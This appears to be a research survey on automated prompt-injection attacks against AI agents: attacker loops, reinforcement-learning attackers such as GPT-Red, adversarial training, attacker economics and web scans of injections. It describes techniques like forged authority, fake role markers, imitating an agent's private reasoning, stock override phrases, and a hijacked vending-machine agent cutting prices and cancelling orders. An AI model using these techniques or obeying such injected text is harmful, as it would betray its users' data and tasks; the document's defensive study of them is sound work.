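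### How the loop works

Suppose a company tests its email assistant against the bank-statement attack. It sets up a copy of the assistant with a fake mailbox, and it gives the user's task, the notice and the attack's goal to a second model, which acts as the attacker. The attacker writes an injection, a program adds it to the notice and runs the assistant, and ordinary code checks whether a bank statement went out. If not, the attacker reviews what the assistant did and writes another injection.

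In the earlier notation, the next attempt is *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *A*(*g*, *k*, *h*ᵢ), where *h*ᵢ is the record of the first *i* attempts and their results. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which model (*m*) or defence (*d*) it faces, because it gradually learns from the record what both let through.

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) adds a judge, which reads the transcript of a failed attempt and identifies why it failed. For example, the assistant may have treated the injected text as data and ignored it, or flagged it as out of place. The attacker, not the judge, decides what to change. The attacker also sees the surrounding document, with its last attempt blanked out, so that it can match the document's style.

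A company testing its own assistant can run this loop far more easily than a criminal can, because it sees everything the assistant does and its failed attempts alert nobody. It also has reason to want more attacks than people can write. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPT-Red* that collections of human-written attacks are so small that a model can overfit to their patterns and stay vulnerable to new ones. Outside firms run such tests too, and Reflection lists Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, among the third-party tests of its Beam model before release.

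### Search, revision and reinforcement learning

Some programs search for effective injections by keeping a pool of candidates, altering the promising ones and dropping the rest. AgentVigil borrows from fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) rewrites each injection in several ways and drops the versions that a judge scores lowest. The genetic search that Nasr and colleagues used keeps different kinds of candidates in its pool. TAP and the genetic search can each run the agent about 250 times on a single case. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PIPETTE* that running both on 420 AgentDojo cases could take 209,160 agent runs for each defence tested.

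Other programs make more use of the reasons for failure. In *IterInject*, a model revises each injection using a structured diagnosis of why it failed, and also improves its stock of starting texts. This produced measurable gains even against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Muzzle, which attacks web agents, also chooses where to place the injection. Feedback seems to help. When Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a fixed number of queries, it succeeded more often if it could see its earlier attempts than if each attempt was independent, and the gap was larger with more queries.

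Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself, so that wording that worked becomes more likely next time. In a common version, the attacker writes a group of injections for the same case. An injection with reward *R*ᵢ then gets the score

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the attacker writes eight injections, and one succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The successful one scores about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so training makes the attacker more likely to write injections like the one that worked. If all eight fail, they all get the same reward, so the attacker learns nothing, which is a serious problem against a robust model.

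Chen, Zhang and Tramèr get around this by using another model to judge whether each new attempt looks more likely to succeed than the best one so far, so two failures can receive different rewards. On AgentDojo's banking cases, their full method succeeded 36.6% of the time against GPT-5-nano. The rate fell to 25.0% without the comparisons and to 17.4% with neither the comparisons nor any training. Training mattered much less against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, where the untrained version already succeeded 90.5% of the time and the full method 97.7%.

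Chen, Zhang and Tramèr's method runs a new search for each case. Wen and colleagues' RL-Hammer (2025) and Yin and colleagues' PISmith (2026) instead train one attacker on many tasks so it can write injections for new ones. This training takes more queries. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, RL-Hammer used 3,900 queries on 114 banking tasks, while their own method used at most 260 for each suffix.

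### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, published in July 2026, applies reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which makes it the largest published training run devoted to safety.

GPT-Red starts from GPT-5.5 and trains by self-play, learning at the same time as the defenders it attacks. In each round, the program picks a task, a place for the injection and a goal. GPT-Red tests drafts of the injection on a defender, then submits a final version. It earns a reward if the attack follows the rules and works, while the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

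The rules limit the automated attacker to changing one tool result or a few unprivileged files. But it usually sees the user's latest message and the original document, and it sometimes sees the defender's full response and the probability of each word. Few real attackers would have all of this information.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. It succeeded more often than the human contestants, and more often than GPT-5.5 with the same access to the defender. They also tested it on an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real system to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. It used invented metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

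### Results on newer models

Damianakis and Psounis compared several automated attackers on AgentDojo. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models. AutoPI needs no training. Damianakis and Psounis ran one version that repeatedly rewrites AgentDojo's standard template, and another that writes an injection for each of 132 entries in their classification of techniques, then revises the ones that fail.

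| Attacker | Training, in GPU-hours | Attempts per case on Qwen | ASR on Qwen3.6-35B | ASR on Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard template | None | 1 | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| PIMiner | About 2 | 32 | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| Curriculum-trained attacker | At least 78 | 41 | 84.1% | 5.2% |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | None | 601 | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | None | 529 | 42.9% | 6.2% |

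Each figure is the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked, out of about 949 cases on Qwen and 97 on Haiku. The attempt limits on Qwen differ because no automated attacker may use more compute, including training, than AutoPI's full sweep used. PIMiner gets few attempts because it writes about ten thousand tokens for each one.

Automation made attacks much more successful on Qwen but barely helped on Haiku. A single try with the template succeeded in four of the 97 Haiku cases, and hundreds of attempts per case with AutoPI succeeded in six. The models that wrote the injections had at most 35 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better. Damianakis and Psounis didn't test the strongest targets, such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because it would have cost too much.

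### Tailored wording and repeated techniques

An automated attacker can write a different text for each case and still use the same trick. The attacker in *Learning to Inject* keeps a handwritten template and learns only a suffix of up to 30 tokens. Although it could find a new suffix for each case, it often returned to a family of nonsense strings built around one repeated word. One of these suffixes succeeded in 70 of the 949 AgentDojo cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 53 on GPT-4o-mini, but only two on GPT-5-nano. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr suspect that the strings came from examples in the attacker's prompt.

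So one suffix worked on many tasks, but its 70 successes were only 7.4% of the benchmark, compared with 58.0% when the attacker searched separately for each case. It's also unclear how much the suffix contributed, because the paper describes it attached to two different templates. According to the main text, the attacker adds it to AgentDojo's plainest template, which by itself succeeded in about five cases on this model. An appendix shows it attached to the standard template, which by itself succeeded in about 224. If the attacker used the standard template, adding the reused suffix would have reduced the successes from about 224 to 70.

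In further tests, the result depended heavily on the cases. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr added suffixes learned on five banking cases, unchanged, to eight cases from all four environments. These suffixes succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 16 banking tasks that shared one attacker goal, suffixes from the same method succeeded only 1.7% of the time on the same model.

The attackers that write whole injections also reuse the same techniques. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label the techniques in each successful injection, without showing it which attacker wrote the text. More than 99% of the curriculum-trained attacker's successful injections claimed some authority, and about as many presented the request as a step in the user's task. PIMiner used its most common technique in 93% of its successes. When AutoPI rewrote the standard template, 99% of its successes kept at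 least one of the template's techniques.

GPT-Red's published examples also combine tailoring with a reusable idea. In several, the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. The imitation mentions details of the user's task, but the technique could be adapted to almost any task. It is similar to forging role markers, and Ye and colleagues found it independently while studying how models confuse the sources of text.

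Automation therefore does produce context-aware injections, but many of them reuse the same techniques across targets, much as a template would. This is efficient for an attacker, but it may be a serious weakness in the injections as training data for a defense.

### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Adversarial training means collecting attacks that work and training the model to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested the natural assumption that a better attacker supplies better training material. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, with Qwen3-4B as the target. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282 successful injections, while PISmith broke 68.75% and collected 7,132.

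He and colleagues then retrained the target on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour, and did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the retrained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that weren't used in training: ChatInject, TAP and the genetic search. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful attack broke. The last column is for training on attacks collected by PIPETTE, their own system.

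| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

With reinforcement learning on Qwen, the larger collection left the model much easier to hijack (47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5%). PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in both Llama setups, making three of the four setups overall.

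The test had only 40 cases, though, and outside the first row PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by just one or two. Even a gap of 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. The cases were also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the original Qwen model. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed across AgentDojo.

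Differences in usefulness complicate the comparison as well. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on PISmith's attacks completed 60.8% of ordinary user tasks, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's completed 54.6%. An agent that gives up more often leaves attackers fewer chances. That effect can't explain the Llama results with the same training method, where the PISmith version was slightly easier to hijack and less useful.

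The experiment shows that an attacker's success rate is a poor predictor of how useful its attacks are as training data. It doesn't establish that more attacks make a defence worse.

### Why measures of wording miss the problem

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to strategy collapse, in which the attacker settles on one strategy and uses it everywhere. The usual reward encourages this. If claiming that the user's task is finished works on 100 tasks, the attacker earns the same for repeating it as for finding 100 different strategies, and repeating it is much easier.

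Both tools include measures to reduce this risk by encouraging variety. PISmith rewards less predictable wording, but largely withdraws the reward once attacks start to work. RL-Hammer can reward injections that share few phrases or have different numerical representations. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the attacker earned these rewards by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text.

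Fitting injections to their context makes the problem worse. Suppose an attacker writes one injection stating that the water notice has already been summarised and requesting a bank statement, and another stating that an invoice has been paid and requesting a password. The two differ in subject and share few words, so they would score as diverse on a measure of wording. But both rely on the false claim that the user's task is complete, and a model that learned to recognise this trick could resist both.

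### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE tries to measure an injection's strategy directly. A language model reads each successful injection and explains how the text redirects the agent, without mentioning the specific task. PIPETTE then turns these explanations into lists of numbers and looks for 32 recurring components that can be combined to reproduce those lists. These components form a dictionary of known strategies.

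When the attacker finds another working injection, a second model grades how completely the known strategies explain it, from 0 to 1. If *E* is this grade, the reward for novelty is

*r* = *s*(1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. A reworded version of a known attack might have *E* = 0.9 and earn 0.1, while an unfamiliar one with *E* = 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing for novelty, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense. This is added to the ordinary reward for success.

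The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries. If it never updated the dictionary, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for the rest of training, and if it deleted old entries, the attacker could cycle through the same few strategies.

He et al. also used the grade to compare the collections, building a dictionary from each tool's attacks on Qwen and measuring how well it explained ChatInject's attacks. The average grade reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE, but levelled off at about 0.20 for RL-Hammer and showed no sustained rise for PISmith. This supports their explanation, although nobody has checked the grading model against human judgments.

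Training on PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust model in all four setups. But PIPETTE collected the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen) and sampled 12 tasks at each training step, while the other tools sampled four. Some of its advantage may come from the additional tasks. A cleaner test would give every tool the same tasks and train on equal numbers of attacks, so that only the variety of strategies differed.

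### Other ways to get variety

AutoPI takes its strategies from a list of techniques instead of waiting for an attacker to discover them. In one case, a user wanted an article summarised and sent to a colleague, and the attacker wanted the colleague to receive a phishing link. AutoPI adapted the list's generic entry on error messages to this task by writing a line that looked like an error from a failed summary, with the link as a fallback.

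AutoPI's successful injections on Qwen3.6-35B covered 31 of 34 techniques, compared with 22 for the next-best attacker. Part of that lead comes from scoring AutoPI on the same classification that guides it. The lead shrinks to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 when each attacker contributes 98 successes. Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a model on AutoPI's attacks, so they haven't tested whether the extra coverage improves a defence.

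Wallace and colleagues use a third approach, which is to vary the defenders that GPT-Red trains against. They required that GPT-Red not collapse to a single style of attack, but in early runs against one defender it often did. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that GPT-Red found against one didn't always work on the other eight, so it had learned to look for individual weaknesses. However, the evidence that its strategies are diverse comes largely from reading its attacks. An attacker that fitted one strategy to each model's peculiarities could also produce attacks that don't always work on other models. PIPETTE's grade or AutoPI's list might detect such an attacker.

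### Training on the attacks

Training a model on many reworded copies of one attack may teach it to resist that attack very well and others hardly at all. Narrow training can even make a model more vulnerable to other attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a system called ReTA. According to Damianakis and Psounis, when ReTA's developers added automatically generated attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They also report a case from Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user had pasted.

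A test that uses a strong general attacker may not cover every technique either. In Google DeepMind tests cited by Damianakis and Psounis, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use forged conversation turns, the model held out in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used forged turns, but evidently didn't use them well enough.

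Besides varying the attacks used in training, a defender can change what the model learns from each one. ReTA trains the model to check whether an action serves the user's task, instead of looking for signs of an injection. Adding this reasoning to training on attacks lowered the genetic search's success rate from 40.0% to 27.5%. PIPETTE's full training includes a similar check, along with feedback on which words in the agent's response led it towards the attack. On the 40 hard cases, this training cut the genetic search's success rate from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. The search used a four-billion-parameter model to write its injections, so these defences still need testing against a stronger attacker.

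OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues left GPT-Red's strongest attacks, some datasets and all agentic coding tasks out of GPT-5.6's training so that they could test the model on them. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack they replayed from the 2025 contest, except for one recorded success that they judged a grading error. Across the held-out groups, it resisted from just over half to 89% of attacks.

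## Cost, and what attackers choose in practice

A company testing its own assistant can afford hundreds of attempts on one case, because finding a weakness is worth more to it than the computing time. A criminal has to cover the cost of every attempt with the money from successful ones. Tailoring an injection to each target can therefore reduce the criminal's profit, even when it works more often, if the extra successes earn less than the tailoring costs.

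### A simple model

Let *N* be the number of targets, *p* the success rate, *V* the average value of a success to the attacker, and *c* the cost per target. Let *F* be the fixed cost of preparing the attack, such as writing a template or building a program that tailors injections. The attacker's profit is

*N*(*pV* − *c*) − *F*.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use much the same formula for cyberattacks in general. Write *p*₁ and *c*₁ for a tailored injection, and *p*₀ and *c*₀ for a template. If the fixed costs are equal, tailoring pays when

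(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*V* > *c*₁ − *c*₀.

The cost *c*₁ includes reconnaissance, which means finding out what the target system reads, which tools it has and what its user is doing.

Suppose a stolen bank statement is worth $20 to a fraudster. A template gets one from 0.5% of targets, and an injection tailored to each target gets one from 5%. The extra 4.5 percentage points are worth $0.90 per target, so tailoring is profitable only if it costs less than that. If a program can tailor each injection for $0.30, the fraudster gains $0.60 per target. If the program costs $9,000 more to build than the template, it pays for itself after 15,000 targets.

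The limit rises in proportion to the value of a success. The last column converts it into working time at $35 an hour.

| Value of one success | Most worth spending on tailoring, per target | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.009 | 1 second |
| $20 | $0.90 | 1.5 minutes |
| $2,000 | $90 | 2.6 hours |

Once a filter recognises a template, it also blocks every later copy. Suppose the fraudster plans to send 100,000 emails and the filter starts blocking the template after 20,000. The template's average success rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the limit on tailoring costs rises only from $0.90 to $0.98, because the template was earning so little anyway. If the template had worked 4% of the time before the filter blocked it, the limit would rise from $0.20 to $0.84. So a filter gives attackers a strong reason to tailor only if the template was working well.

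The fraudster could also write another template. If a new one costs $50 and lasts for 20,000 emails, the replacement adds a quarter of a cent per target. Tailored injections may not escape the filter for long either, since automated attackers often use the same trick in different words.

### Why mass attacks used to win

Before language models, tailoring an attack took human work. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares scalable attacks, whose cost grows much more slowly than the number of targets, with targeted attacks, whose cost grows in proportion to it. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. An attacker who spent $2,800 on minimum-wage labor, at one hour per target, would reach 386 people and would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per person to match the campaign's earnings.

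A higher success rate alone can't close a gap that large. Herley cites an experiment in which generic phishing emails succeeded 16% of the time and personalised ones 72%, or 4.5 times as often. The attacker has to make up the rest by choosing richer victims. Targeted attacks therefore make sense when a few people are worth far more than everyone else and the attacker can tell who they are.

The spammer couldn't afford to personalise emails either. The campaign earned $0.000008 per email, so even if personalising had made 4.5 times as many succeed, it would have brought in less than $0.00003 more per email.

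Reconnaissance can cost more than the information is worth. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally get an attacker into the owner's bank account. An attacker who found out the names of a million people's dogs would still lose money.

An attacker also wastes money on people who could never be victims. In prompt injection, a viable victim is someone whose assistant will read the attacker's text and can access what the attacker wants. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) works out what it takes to find such people. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else.

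Even a successful attack may bring in little money. Herley points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need accomplices to move the money on, and these are scarce. *V* therefore has to be the average amount the attacker keeps per successful attack. If a thief can cash in only a few of a thousand stolen passwords, that average may be very low.

### How language models make tailoring cheaper

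Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to choose between reaching many targets and tailoring attacks to a few, and that language models could let them do both. Spear phishing, in which attackers write a scam email for a particular person, provides the best evidence on cost.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues report that they needed about 23 minutes to research a target by hand and 10 minutes to write the phishing email. Their automated system did both for about four cents.

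They then sent emails to 101 people, recruited mostly through universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing. A generic scam email got 12% of its recipients to click on a link. An email written by human experts got 54%, as did the automated emails. Automated emails that a person had checked and edited got 56%.

To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to one. They tried several values for the second figure, which they borrowed from ordinary marketing. These are the results per email at a wage of $5.47 an hour, before the cost of building the system:

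| Email | Click rate | Average earnings | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 11.5% | $0.37 | $1.38 | −$1.01 |
| Human experts | 54.2% | $1.73 | $2.75 | −$1.01 |
| Automated | 53.8% | $1.72 | $0.14 | $1.58 |

The study puts the cost of building the system at $16,120, so the system would break even after about 10,000 targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), a later version, reports the same click rates and estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

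However, the calculation overstates the cost of the human experts' emails. It counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient, although the experts wrote one email, about a research project, and used it for their whole group of 25. Counting the 30 minutes once turns the loss into a profit of about $1.61 per email, slightly more than the automated system made. The calculation also overstates the cost of the generic email, since a spammer doesn't rewrite it for each person.

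An email fitted to a group did as well as emails fitted to individuals, and cost no more. Each of the 54% figures comes from about 25 people and could be wrong by 20 percentage points, so a real difference between them might not show. Heiding and colleagues also doubt that one email would work on a larger and more varied group.

A much larger experiment also suggests that automation is cheap. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues emailed 7,700 people, starting their research on each person with only an email address. Each personalised email cost about three US cents, according to Phishing Tackle, a security training company. BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, reports in its announcement *AI Goes Phishing* that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.4, though the headline gives the figure as three.

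Cheaper attacks need less accurate targeting. If a success is worth $20, an attacker spending $1 per attack needs one in 20 to succeed to break even. At four cents per attack, one in 500 is enough. If one person in 10,000 is a viable victim, an attacker spending $1 per attack has to select targets by a sign that is 500 times as common among viable victims as in the whole population. At four cents, the sign only has to be 20 times as common.

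### Reconnaissance and wrong details

An attacker may need very little material to research a target. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, generated emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. They found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough, because later posts added little new information. A typical email used only one or two facts about its target, and the model made up most of the other names and details.

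Made-up details can make a target suspicious. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. Each additional level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale, and the odds that people said they would click rose by 28%. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a colleague would normally have used a different channel. They knew the emails were fake, so the study measured how convincing the emails seemed, not how many people would have clicked.

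Such mistakes lower the attacker's success rate. The automated system that Heiding and colleagues built found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets. If the fraudster's tailored injection works 5% of the time with good information and never without it, its overall success rate is 4.4%. The most it is worth spending on tailoring then falls from $0.90 to $0.78.

These studies measured how people react, and language models may react differently. In Han and colleagues' tests of ContextLure on models, adding a fact from the user's conversation to a request that already sounded urgent or important raised the success rate by 6.6 percentage points. If a successful attack earns $20, that fact is worth roughly $1.32 at most, which would hardly cover the cost of breaking into the conversation to get it.

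An attacker may also have to pay for trial runs. The generator built by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr needed up to 260 runs per case to beat the best template by 34.4 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash. If each success is worth $20, that improvement is worth $6.88 per case, so 260 runs would be profitable only if each cost less than 2.6 cents. The attacker would also need a copy of the target to practise on.

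An attacker can avoid some of these costs by writing an injection that makes the victim's assistant do the reconnaissance. Carlini and colleagues tested how well models could find valuable secrets in half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional search tool cost $1.50 to run. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100 but found about twice as many passwords. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably identified that one employee was having an affair, and running it on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars.

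Those are 2025 prices, and Carlini and colleagues expected them to fall. But an attacker who hijacks an assistant doesn't have to pay them, because the victim or the victim's employer is already paying for the model. EchoLeak worked this way, telling Copilot to find the most sensitive information it could. The attacker can send everyone the same text and still get information chosen for its value to each victim.

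### Injections on the public web

The injections that researchers have found on public websites are mostly low-effort templates. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The pages came from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After removing false matches, such as articles about prompt injection, they had 12,075 injections on 285 sites. Damianakis and Psounis cite a rate of about 10 injections per million addresses, which comes from this scan.

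Two search engines for internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 injections, for a total of 15,387. These came from only 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. About 99% of the injections were direct attempts to override the model's task.

Some injections had more than one purpose, so these categories overlap:

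| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Many of the people who placed the injections were trying to keep bots away from their own websites. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the injections themselves. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. An operator can add the same header to every page by changing one setting, so each page takes almost no work.

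Such an operator doesn't need a high success rate, and probably won't get one. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing 100 of the injections, and gave them each page in four formats:

| Format | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
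| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows which passages were hidden from human readers, so a hidden instruction looks like part of the article. Some runs failed because HTML code and complete server responses were too long for some models. Excluding those runs raises the injection success rates for these two formats only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so length explains little of the difference from plain text.

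The plain-text rate may be lower than the rate at which models obey injections they have read. Plain text leaves out HTTP headers, so a model can't follow instructions placed there. The experiment also tested only summaries, and an agent with tools might behave differently.

A few of the injections suited their setting. For example, 48 promoted job candidates to screening software, and some were meant to make search assistants treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject. Their writers knew what kind of system would read the page and had a goal that suited it, but the wording was still usually a stock override with a name or topic filled in.

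### Google's scan

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It looked for popular injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and had people check the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, instructions for summarising the page, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One injection sent agents to a page that never finished loading.

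Some injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but they were simple, and many looked like experiments by individual website authors. Google found few attempts to use the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers hadn't yet used these methods on a large scale.

Google reports that the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the counts, so this could mean an increase from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because criminals have begun to automate their work with AI agents.

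Some attacks already show signs of organisation. One promotional injection found by Google seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, a security company, saw the same templates on several domains and took this as evidence of shared tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

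### What a phrase search misses

Both scans began by searching for known phrases, so they were bound to find mostly templates. Suppose the web contained 1,000 template injections and 1,000 tailored ones, and a search found 90% of the templates and 1% of the tailored injections. It would return 900 templates and 10 tailored injections, so templates would make up about 99% of the results even though they were only half of the injections on the web.

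The same problem affects the finding that 99% of injections override the model's task, because many of the search phrases were overrides, such as instructions to ignore previous commands. The note about company policy that got past Protect AI's detector contains none of these phrases, so neither scan would likely have found it. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound on explicit injections and acknowledge that they may have missed implicit ones.

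Both scans also covered public web pages, where tailoring is unusually difficult because an attacker seldom knows who will read the page or what those readers will ask. Common Crawl doesn't contain emails, shared documents or company chat, which offer much better opportunities to learn about the target. It also leaves out most social media, and a website could hide an injection from the archive by showing it only to AI agents.

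The scans therefore show that templates are common on the public web, but they provide little evidence of how common tailored injections are elsewhere. Disclosed attacks don't settle the question either. Researchers developed EchoLeak, for example, and it had no known victims.

Ordinary cybercrime suggests that reusable and tailored attacks can coexist. Francia and colleagues cite FBI figures in which phishing and spoofing make up a large share of complaints. The highest median losses come from business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as an executive or a supplier. The same researchers warn that the counting methods in industry reports vary too much to show whether phishing is becoming more targeted.

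### Which attackers each approach suits

The cost model suggests different choices for different attackers:

| Attacker | Likely choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Website owner who wants to disrupt bots | Template | One setting covers every page |
| Seller who wants assistants to recommend a product | Template with the product's details added | The readers are unknown, but the seller knows the product |
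| Thief who will take data from any user of one assistant | Text fitted to the assistant and its defences | The same text works on many users |
| Fraudster who knows which companies pay large invoices | Text fitted to the company and the payment | One success could pay for hours of research |
| Dishonest supplier or employee | Text fitted to the user's task | The attacker already has the information |

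The supplier is an exception to Herley's argument that targeted attackers need unusually valuable victims. A supplier who writes the invoice already knows what the customer ordered and how much it cost, so tailoring the attack requires no extra reconnaissance and can be worthwhile even when the sum is small. The supplier may have more to lose from being caught, though, because the customer knows who sent the invoice.

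The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. A spammer can ignore 995 failures in 1,000 attempts. When an attacker wants data from one particular company, however, an obvious template may alert its security staff and make every later attempt harder. Careful tailoring is therefore worth more to this attacker than the simple formula suggests, because a failure can also mean losing the chance to try again.

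Attackers can also spread the cost of tailoring across a group. Suppose a building manager sends the notice about the water shut-off to 200 residents, and an attacker gets a copy. The attacker could spend ten minutes writing an injection that fits the notice, then send the same altered version to all 200. At $35 an hour, the writing time costs about three cents per resident. The injection would closely fit the document and residents' likely questions about it, but would be nearly as cheap per person as a template.
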